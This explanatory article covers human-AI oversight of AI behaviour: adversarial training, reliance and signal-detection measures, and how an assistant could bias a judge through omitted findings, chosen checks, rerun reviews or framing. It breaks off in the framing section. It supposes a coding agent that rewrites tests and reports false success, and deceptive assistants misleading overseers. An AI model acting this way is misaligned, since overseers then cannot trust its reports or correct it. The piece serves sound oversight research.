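# Manipulation and overreliance when humans judge acceptability through an AI assistant

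## What does it mean to judge acceptability through an AI assistant?

Developers train an AI model by rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others. Good average behaviour is enough for most purposes, but some behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the system, could do so much damage that even rare instances matter. Several plans for AI safety therefore add a separate test, in which a person (the judge) looks at what the model (the target model) did and decides whether it was acceptable (the verdict). When the behaviour is hard to assess, the judge works with a second AI system (the assistant). The assistant then influences the verdict, even though the verdict is meant to be a human check on AI.

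### Searching for bad behaviour

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model behaves badly and then training the model on them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one version in *learning with catastrophes* (2016) as a game between the target model and an adversary, which is also an AI system:

1. The adversary makes up a situation and the target model acts in it, which produces a transcript.
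2. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the target model did something catastrophic.
3. If it did, the transcript enters the target model's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with a reward of +1. The search starts afresh.
4. If it did not, the adversary receives −1 and tries again. After a set number of failures in a row the game stops, and the target model moves on to real work.

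Christiano doubted that this could work on its own but thought it would combine with other techniques.

An adversary is useful because ordinary testing can miss rare failures. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, considers a target model that has behaved acceptably in all *n* of its training steps. He assumes that the steps are independent and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* steps is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), or about 91 per cent for 100,000 clean training steps and a million steps in use. Hubinger calls the assumption about failure rates conservative, since one might hope that failures are rarer than it implies. A deceptive model would be even harder to catch, because it might misbehave only on inputs that nobody can construct in advance. Hubinger's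 "relaxed" version therefore lets the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing an input, and the judge has to estimate what the target model would do in it.

All of this requires deciding what counts as bad. Hubinger adopts two conditions from Christiano. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard problem much harder.

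The conditions are in tension, since a stricter standard protects more but is harder to meet. An honest mistake can therefore be acceptable. No model gets everything right, so a standard that forbade error would break the second condition, and the average reward already covers ordinary competence. A model that does nothing interesting is also acceptable. The standard might forbid deception or resistance to human correction.

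Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. An agent whose fix does not work has made a mistake, which is acceptable behaviour, but it is unacceptable for the agent to rewrite the tests so that the broken fix passes and then report success. The two cases can look very similar in a log of several hundred steps, and a judge who knows only that the program still fails cannot tell which one happened.

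### The injury experiment of 2022

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the research group Redwood Research that relied on human labels throughout. The experiment is dated, and the model they attacked was tiny by current standards, with 304 million parameters, but each part of the procedure is easy to see.

One language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character. People judged whether each passage contained an injury, using the team's definition. To count, the new sentence had to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect, and the harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted. More than 100 people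 labelled passages "yes", "no" or "unsure", though 25 of them supplied over 95 per cent of the labels. The team trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as "yes".

The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it failed to flag, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these into thousands more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier. People labelled each batch before the team trained on it. By the end, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. The adversarial rounds didn't measurably change performance on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries with or without them.

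Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described the results as weaker than the team had hoped. A team member took about 40 minutes to create a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but which the classifier gave only a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury.

The labels are better evidence than the classifier of how people judge. Two people labelling the same passage disagreed 0.39 per cent of the time on ordinary passages and 10.2 per cent of the time on adversarial ones, even though the team had chosen injuries because non-experts could recognise them. The contractors had been told to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they drifted towards borderline cases, where people are least sure of their verdicts. Any search for failures is likely to turn up such cases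 too.

The experiment applies only partly to judging acceptability. Redwood Research conceded that the classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a scene, which would be excused as an honest mistake under Hubinger's standard. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that one half of the alignment problem is that some failures are too serious to happen even once, and the other is that people struggle to say whether an action was good at all. The injury experiment addressed the first half, and the researchers assumed a judge who could safely recognise a catastrophe in any new example.

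### The judge gets help

Christiano recognized in 2016 that a human judge alone would be inadequate for powerful systems, because such a system might take a catastrophic action that looks inoffensive. Christiano proposed using a human and an AI as the judge, which together would be more competent than the system being trained.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided crowd workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same questions. The workers' majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent of the test questions, and the model was right on 68.9 per cent. Most of these were quiz, reasoning and reading questions, and the workers were not specialists, so the gap is weak evidence of how an expert judge of AI behaviour would compare. The results on deception are more relevant, and they are mixed. On SHADE-Arena, a test built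 around sabotage by AI agents, the workers scored 42.2 per cent and the model 57.8 per cent. On Hidden Agenda, another deception test, the workers scored slightly higher than the model. Each of these comparisons rests on about 60 questions.

Leaving the verdict entirely to the AI would mean losing human judgment that could correct some of its mistakes. AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, as Xu and colleagues point out, and people tend to make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that on 12.7 per cent of 3,957 safety-relevant questions, unaided groups of three people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong.

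A human and a model combined are called an "amplified overseer". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) writes this as Amp(*M*), where a human answers a question with access to a model *M*. Several of the proposals then train *M* to lower the probability of catastrophe as assessed by Amp(*M*). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal of such schemes as a verdict as good as one from a person who understood every reason behind the system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it.

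Hubinger's notation uses the same letter for the target model and the assistant. An assistant that is a copy of the target model has the advantage of knowing whatever the target knows. But if the target is deceptive, the copy may be too, and it may mislead the judge. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes success conditional on the target model being unable to trick the amplified overseer into finding it acceptable. One suggestion in the paper is to use an older copy, from a stage of training when the developers still had grounds to trust it.

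An AI assistant can help a judge in several ways. Given the coding agent's log, it could write a summary, quote evidence such as the lines where the agent changed the test files, or write a critique explaining why those changes look wrong. It could also propose a verdict and say how confident it is. A judge can check a quoted line against the log in seconds, but a bare verdict such as "Acceptable, 95 per cent" contains nothing to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that such differences affect how much people over-rely on the help. Quoted lines can still mislead the judge, because the assistant chose which ones to quote.

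### Manipulation and overreliance

An assistant manipulates the judge when it influences the verdict by means other than helping the judge see what is true and relevant. Overreliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, in cases the judge would have got right alone. Underreliance, the opposite failing, is rejecting the assistant's help when it is right.

Overreliance can happen without manipulation. For example, an assistant might misread the log and propose "acceptable", even though nothing in its training favoured misleading anyone. The judge would have noticed the rewritten tests by reading the log, but skims the proposal and signs it.

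Manipulation can also occur without overreliance. Suppose the agent did rewrite the tests and the judge is about to accept its work. The assistant changes the judge's mind with alarming language about rogue machines instead of pointing to the rewritten lines. The verdict is now correct, so the judge has not followed a wrong assistant. But the verdict is still unreliable, because the same language would have worked against an agent that had done nothing wrong.

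Neither definition mentions intent. An assistant rewarded in training for winning verdicts could learn manipulative habits simply because they worked. Manipulation and overreliance also need different remedies. Making the assistant more honest does not fix overreliance in a judge who never checks, and a careful judge can still be misled by a skilful selection of evidence. The distinction complicates experiments too, because overreliance depends on what the judge would have decided alone, so measures of influence must include that comparison.

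Shi and colleagues come close to isolating overreliance, because no part of their set-up was designed to persuade anyone of a wrong answer. To discourage deference, one of their assistants showed people up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and 20.6 per cent with it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, may explain the drop. However, Shi and colleagues treat their comparison of conditions as observational, and the advice on screen was not always Sonnet's own answer, so the 16-point difference is not a clean estimate of the harm caused by the help.

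### When the errors are all of one kind

A false acceptance is a verdict of "acceptable" on unacceptable behaviour. Comparing judges by their number of false acceptances can be misleading when the purpose is training.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge sees 1,000 behaviours, of which 50 are unacceptable, with ten examples of each of five kinds. Working alone, the judge misses 15 at random, about three of each kind. With an assistant, the judge misses only 10, but they are all ten cases of an agent rewriting its tests, which the assistant always summarises as "test maintenance".

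| | Judge alone | Judge with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Chance of a penalty for rewriting tests | 70% | 0% |
| Chance of a penalty for each of the other four kinds | 70% | 100% |

The assisted judge has the better score. But the unaided judge penalizes a target model seven times in ten for rewriting its tests, which should discourage the behavior. The assisted judge never penalizes it, so training will strengthen the behavior if rewriting tests also earns a higher reward on the task.

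The adversary in Christiano's game receives −1 for every transcript the judge passes, so if the judge keeps passing rewritten tests, the adversary learns to stop looking for them. Repeated examination does not help either, because a behaviour in the judge's blind spot gets through every time. If misses were random and independent, with a 30 per cent chance each time, a bad behaviour would have about six chances in a million of getting through ten examinations in a row. Unaided people also have blind spots, and no real judge errs purely at random, but an assistant may concentrate the errors and give every judge who uses it the same ones.

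There is evidence of such a shift. Shi and colleagues tested a second assistant that split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions that the underlying Gemini model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. In the task closest to judging acceptability, people answered questions about an AI agent's plans, some of them unsafe. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent without help to 81.2 per cent with the candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with the split questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose. The help made people more willing to accept plans, and their remaining errors overlapped more with the model's. The effect is weaker than in the invented case, where a whole category vanishes, but it is in the same direction.

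AI judges working without a human can err mostly in one direction. In *OSReward* (2026), models had to decide whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. Two-thirds of their errors were accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this was the most common error for every judge compared. A person who defers to such an assistant adopts its leniency. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that an optimiser can exploit leniency because its errors run in a consistent direction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes that a student model avoids some of a weaker teacher's errors, but expects training to favour fitting the systematic ones.

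*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a similar real case in medicine, in which a model was rewarded during training for meeting a written checklist. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it rated its answers lower for factual correctness. The paper advises teams to re-examine a random sample of cases where two evaluators agree, since both may have made the same error. In the invented example, a team that rechecked only the cases where judge and assistant disagreed would never find the rewritten tests.

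## How can one measure an assistant's influence on a verdict?

Counting correct verdicts with and without an assistant can hide harm, because help on the cases the assistant gets right can outweigh damage on the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The paper's estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, for an overall gain of about three points.

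Researchers have to split results by whether the assistant was right, because overall reliance can improve without people getting better at rejecting wrong advice, which is where a human check on the AI is needed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

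A study should also compare assisted judges with people working alone and with someone who always copies the assistant. Suppose that judges are right 70 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with help, while the assistant is right 85 per cent of the time. The help raises the judges' accuracy by ten points, but they would gain another five by copying the assistant. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the better of human alone and AI alone as the minimum that the two together should beat.

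In safety work, copying the assistant's verdicts serves only as a baseline for comparison, because it would leave the assistant's blind spots unchecked. Copying scores zero on yes-or-no verdicts that the assistant gets wrong. If assisted judges also score close to zero on those verdicts, and unaided judges do not, the assisted judges are doing very little independent checking.

### Weight of advice

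Some judges give a number instead of a yes or no, such as the probability that a behaviour was unacceptable. Psychologists measure the pull of advice on such estimates with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a judge starts at 20 per cent, the assistant proposes 80 and the judge settles on 50, the weight of advice is 30/60, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. So the way developers introduce an assistant to judges may affect its influence, whatever the assistant says.

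Very different habits can produce the same average weight. As Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it completely the other three times, leaving those verdicts to the assistant. Averaging one's own judgment with the advice was the most common habit among the 89 people in the experiment, who estimated the mix of blue and orange pixels on a screen, but a safety team would still want to look at the whole distribution of weights.

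The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the initial estimate. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in people with schizophrenia, had to drop 2.3 per cent of answers for this reason. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right.

### The two reliance rates

For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest measure is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of decisions that match the system's. This measure also counts verdicts the judge would have reached without the assistant.

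Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking for a verdict first, then showing the advice and letting the person revise. They keep only the cases where the first verdict and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the judge was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the judge switched.
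- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the judge was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the judge held firm.

One minus relative self-reliance is the rate of overreliance, and one minus relative AI reliance is the rate of underreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on about 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without explanations and 39 per cent when the AI also highlighted the words behind its advice. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without explanations and 69 per cent with them.

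Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 per cent self-reliance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because people without explanations switched to correct advice 30 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice was. Someone who rarely changes their answer will have a high self-reliance rate even if they can't tell good advice from bad, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

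Both rates leave out the cases where judge and assistant agreed from the start. If both overlook the coding agent's rewritten tests, hearing the assistant say "acceptable" may make the judge more confident in a mistaken verdict, and neither rate will show it. Asking for a first verdict may also change how people treat the advice that follows. For studies without first verdicts, Berger and colleagues estimated how often people switched by comparing them with a separate unaided group. If 60 per cent of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case and 45 per cent of advised people do, the advice has moved 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 25 per cent.

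Guo and colleagues' deeper objection to counting overreliance case by case is that even an ideal judge will sometimes accept a good assistant's error, because nothing in the case revealed it. They define reliance as how often the judge sides with the AI when the two disagree, and overreliance as doing so more often than an ideal judge with the same information would.

This lets them divide lost performance into two parts. Suppose a judge sides with the assistant in 60 per cent of disagreements, when the best rate would have been 80. Some of the loss comes from the rate itself, and would remain even if the judge picked the best possible 60 per cent of cases. The rest comes from picking the wrong cases. Telling judges how accurate the assistant is might fix the rate, but it won't help them spot its errors. The objection is fair to judges, who shouldn't be blamed for missing undetectable errors.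 It matters less for training, because a target model gets the same reward for a false acceptance whether or not the judge was reasonable.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge who starts accepting more bad behaviour may have become worse at recognising it or more lenient. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

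The theory assumes that each behaviour leaves the judge with an impression of how acceptable it looks, and that the judge accepts everything above some threshold. Acceptable behaviours tend to look better than unacceptable ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the groups in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and with the definitions below a negative value means leniency:

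*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of acceptable behaviours that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of unacceptable behaviours that the judge accepts. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is about 0.84.

Take an invented test with 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable behaviours:

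| | Unaided judge | Assisted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable behaviours accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Unacceptable behaviours accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.16 | −0.70 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71% |

The assisted judge is no worse than the unaided one at telling acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones, but it accepts far more readily, including half of the unacceptable behaviours. Accuracy falls by only four points, and only because the test contains so many unacceptable behaviours. If the same two judges saw 1,000 behaviours of which 50 were unacceptable, the assisted judge would be more accurate than the unaided one (89.9 per cent compared with 79.5) but would wrongly accept 25 behaviours instead of 15.

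How strict the threshold should be depends on how common bad behaviour is and how much harm each kind of error does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for this and describes over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". If one behaviour in 20 is unacceptable and only errors do harm, the best threshold under this formula is exactly at the midpoint when a false acceptance does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. The ratio is presumably much higher for behaviour that could do catastrophic damage, so the judge should be stricter than the midpoint in those cases.

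Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift in an experiment. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 outputs, set to be right 70 per cent of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than unaided people's, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. A tool for exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

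Everyone in this experiment began with a strict threshold, so the recommendations made people less strict but not lenient. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles, which is few for detecting a change in sensitivity. Word puzzles are very different from agent logs, and an assistant that tended to raise alarms might shift a judge's threshold in the opposite direction. The warning that two equally accurate designs can produce different errors still applies.

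Berger and colleagues use the same formulas to measure how well people judge the advice itself. Here *H* is the rate at which people accept correct advice that contradicts them, and *F* is the rate for wrong advice. Across the ten datasets these rates were 34 and 20 per cent, which gives *d′* and *c* values of roughly 0.4 and 0.6. People could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice and were reluctant to accept either.

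Serious failures are rare, so a test may well include so few that the judge accepts none of them, and *z* of zero is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. A single *F* would also hide a judge's blind spot for one kind of bad behaviour, so teams need a separate *F* for each kind.

### Randomising the recommendation

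The reliance rates and *d′* can only be calculated if someone knows the right verdict. Researchers can plant bad behaviour in test logs, but in real cases the right verdict may be unknown, and in moral dilemmas people may never agree on one. Researchers can still measure influence in these cases if they randomly choose which verdict the assistant recommends.

Suppose two groups of judges read the same logs. For each log, a coin toss decides which group sees the assistant recommend "acceptable" and which sees it recommend "unacceptable". If judges accept 70 per cent of the logs when the assistant recommends "acceptable" and 45 per cent when it recommends "unacceptable", the recommendation has moved verdicts by 25 percentage points. The logs can't explain this gap, because both groups read the same ones. A gap of zero would mean that judges ignored the recommendation, and a gap of 100 would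 mean that they copied it.

A milder version randomises only whether people see the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of hearings when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent when the judge did not, so the recommendation accounted for only 5.6 points of the agreement. The judge's error rate did not change. Copying the formula would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, at least for predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

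*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that trials like this can underestimate influence if the same person judges cases both with and without the recommendation. A judge who has seen a hundred scores may start to weigh cases the way the scoring formula does, even when the score is hidden. Assigning each judge to only one condition avoids this but requires more judges.

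The main limit of the test is that a gap of 25 points shows how much the assistant influences the verdict, but not whether that influence is good. Following good advice also counts as influence. If the assistant points to the lines where the agent rewrote its tests and the judge changes the verdict, the measured influence rises, as it should. Following a randomised recommendation can also be reasonable, since the judge does not know it was randomised and may have good reason to think the assistant is usually right.

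Researchers can come closer to measuring manipulation by keeping the evidence fixed and randomising only something that should not affect the verdict, such as whether the assistant uses alarming or soothing language. Any difference in verdicts between the groups cannot then come from the evidence.

### What studies measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Only about five measured how the AI's advice changed accuracy compared with having no advice. Twenty included a design in which people decided before seeing the advice. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these are the more careful studies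 in the field.

Measures with the same name are not always comparable. The review's formula for overreliance divides the number of correct first verdicts that people gave up by the number of all initial disagreements, while Schemmer and colleagues divide it by the number of disagreements in which the person was right. If a judge disagrees with the assistant 100 times, is right in 20 of those cases and gives way in ten of those 20, overreliance is 10 per cent by the review's formula and 50 per cent by Schemmer and colleagues' formula.

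Many researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI, which is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice.

Raees and Papangelis list several gaps in the research. Nearly all the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. Most measured one-off interactions, so they cannot show whether judges grow more deferential over weeks of use. The tasks had fixed right answers, and few experiments studied generative AI, whose output is often too open-ended to simply accept or reject. Trained people judging an AI agent's behaviour would typically read long generated summaries, day after day, about cases where the right verdict is sometimes disputed. The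 formulas still apply there, but the published rates don't predict what a safety team would find if it tested its own judges.

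## How can an assistant steer a judge without lying?

An assistant can change a verdict using only true statements, even if it never argues with the judge. It chooses which checks to run, which findings to report and how to word them, and the judge has to reason from that information. A judge can therefore correctly weigh all the evidence they are given and still reach the wrong verdict.

### Leaving findings out

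Suppose the assistant reads the coding agent's log and finds ten independent pieces of evidence about whether the agent behaved acceptably. On average, two-thirds of such evidence is favourable if the agent behaved acceptably, and one-third is if it did not. Each favourable piece therefore doubles the odds that the behaviour was acceptable, and each unfavourable piece halves them. The judge starts from even odds, and the assistant has found three favourable pieces and seven unfavourable ones.

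- If the judge sees all ten, the odds are 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16. The probability that the behaviour was acceptable is about 6 per cent.
- If the judge sees only the three favourable ones, the odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1. The probability is about 89 per cent.

The arithmetic is right in both cases. The judge who saw three findings went wrong only in treating them as all there was.

Economists reply that a judge can assume any withheld result is unfavourable. Suppose the judge knows that the assistant has results from ten checks. An assistant that wants the behaviour accepted will show all ten if all are favourable. If nine are favourable, it will show all nine, because showing eight would make the behaviour look worse than it is. The same reasoning applies at eight, seven and so on, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding a result. A judge who sees three favourable results concludes that the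 other seven were unfavourable, and arrives at 6 per cent without having seen them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this argument, called "unraveling", to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981, and notes that it requires a sender who can prove any true claim.

Dye showed in 1985 that the argument can fail when the judge doesn't know what evidence the sender has. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) explains, a sender with bad evidence can then stay silent and appear to have no evidence.

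Suppose, in the example with ten findings, that the judge knows the assistant reports only favourable evidence and thinks it equally likely that the assistant found three pieces or ten. Three favourable findings out of three would be good evidence that the behaviour was acceptable, while three out of ten would be good evidence that it was not. A judge who weighs the two possibilities correctly will put the probability that the behaviour was acceptable at about 51 per cent. That is 45 points above the figure the full evidence supports, even though the judge knows the assistant's strategy and makes no mistake in the calculation.

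A judge who relies on an assistant to report on a log of several hundred steps is in this position, because only the assistant knows how many notable things the log contains. The assistant can also steer the judge more effectively by including some bad news than by reporting only good news. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender's best strategy is roughly to make an inflated claim and support it with a lot of evidence, in the mix expected if the claim were true. In the example, acceptable behaviour produces about one unfavourable finding for every two favourable ones. An assistant that reported its three favourable findings and one unfavourable finding would look more balanced while hiding the other six unfavourable ones. The sender benefits from having more data to choose from, so long logs make the problem worse.

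People are often less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. People judging AI behaviour will seldom get that feedback, because the evidence an assistant withholds usually stays hidden.

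The average may also hide two very different kinds of judge. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which people estimated an unknown quantity from a set of signals. Most either ignored how the signals had been selected or corrected for it fully, and few corrected for it partially. The paper predicts that clear reminders of the selection would reduce the error, and a safety team could try them with little effort.

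Omitting drawbacks can change expensive decisions. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran an experiment on 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling website, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed strengths and weaknesses, and others saw one that listed only strengths. When the summary was labelled "AI-Generated", 38 of the 22,571 people who saw both strengths and weaknesses bought a car, compared with 87 of the 21,727 who saw only strengths. Without the label, 70 and 85 people bought one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

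Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers expect an AI to have processed many reviews, so they take the weaknesses it lists as widespread problems. If so, a judge might assume that an AI assistant has read the whole log, and take a summary that mentions no problems as a sign that there were none. The experiment involved few purchases, though, and it can't show which shoppers made the better choice.

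Disclosure theory suggests a partial remedy. Someone other than the assistant can write a list of checks in advance and require a result for every one, including "found nothing" and "could not tell", so that the judge knows when a result is missing.

### Choosing the checks

Compulsory reporting doesn't help if the assistant chooses what must be reported. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far someone can influence a decision by choosing which test to run, even if they must report the result honestly. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions from a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The same numbers apply to an assistant that wants acceptances instead of convictions.

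Suppose 30 of every 100 behaviours are acceptable, and the judge accepts a behaviour if it is at least 50% likely to be acceptable. The judge rejects everything without a test, but accepts only the 30 acceptable behaviours with a perfect one.

The assistant can get more behaviours accepted by using a check that misses some of the unacceptable ones. Suppose all 70 unacceptable behaviours involve tampering with the program's tests. In 40 of them the agent deleted tests, and in the other 30 it edited them. Agents that behaved acceptably never deleted any. The assistant searches each log for deleted tests and truthfully reports the result. All 30 acceptable behaviours pass, and so do the 30 unacceptable ones in which the agent edited tests. Half of the 60 that pass are acceptable, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge accepts all 60, including the 30 unacceptable ones.

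This test has not made the judge more accurate. Rejecting everything would have given the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases. Following the test also gives 70 right verdicts, because it adds 30 correct acceptances but also 30 false ones. The assistant, however, now gets 60 acceptances instead of none.

No other test can get more than 60 past this judge. Every group of behaviours that the judge accepts must be at least half acceptable, and there are only 30 acceptable behaviours to go round. In general:

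maximum acceptance rate = prior / threshold

The formula applies when the prior, the share of behaviours that are acceptable, is below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the maximum share of behaviours the judge accepts from 60 per cent to 33 per cent, and a tenth of those acceptances are wrong. To reach that maximum, the assistant has to use a much better test, which lets through only one in 21 of the unacceptable behaviours.

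| Test, per 100 behaviours | Judge's threshold | Accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0.5 or 0.9 | 30 | 0 |
| Passes 3 in 7 unacceptable behaviours | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Passes 1 in 21 unacceptable behaviours | 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 |

A threshold of 0.9 suits a judge who thinks a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection. In this example, the judge still accepts all 30 acceptable behaviours, because they all pass the new test. This depends on the assistant improving its test in response to the stricter threshold. If it kept its old test, which searches for deleted tests, a behaviour that passed would have only a 50 per cent chance of being acceptable, and the judge would reject everything.

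Most behaviour by a well-trained model is probably acceptable, so a prior of 0.3 may be too low. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the prosecutor gains from persuasion only when the prior is below the threshold, because otherwise the judge convicts anyway. If the judge has a prior of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would do best with a test that reveals nothing, and the judge would accept all five unacceptable behaviours in every 100. At a threshold of 0.99, the assistant's best test would get about 96 of the 100 behaviours accepted, including roughly one of the five unacceptable ones.

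These limits depend on strong assumptions. The judge and the assistant start from the same prior, and the judge updates perfectly on the test result. The assistant cannot distort or conceal that result. Above all, the judge knows which test the assistant chose and how often bad behaviour passes it.

A judge who doesn't know the test has no such protection. If the judge wrongly believes that a search for deleted tests catches every kind of tampering, the judge will accept the 30 agents that edited their tests at any threshold. With an even weaker check that passed everything, the judge would accept all 100 behaviours, 70 of them wrongly. Distrusting the assistant completely is safer but makes it useless. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), a prosecutor who cannot commit to a test has no influence, and the judge always acquits. Similarly, a judge who completely distrusts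 the assistant here would reject all 100 behaviours, including the 30 acceptable ones.

An AI assistant could also break the rule against concealment by rerunning a check, which takes little effort, and reporting only the result it wants. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender who runs one test in public and can then run more in private, disclosing only some of the results. Suppose a language model reviews 30 acceptable and 70 unacceptable behaviours. It passes every acceptable one and has a three-in-seven chance of passing an unacceptable one on each run. An assistant that runs the review up to three times per behaviour and reports only a pass would get about 57 of the unacceptable behaviours through, compared with 30 on a single run. A judge who thought the review had run once would accept 87 behaviours and be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. Keeping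 a record of every run where the assistant cannot edit it would prevent this.

### Wording the same facts differently

An assistant can mislead even a perfect reasoner by showing only some of the evidence. Framing works on real people by changing how they respond to the same information. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) defines a framing effect as a change in decision when the same choice is described in different words.

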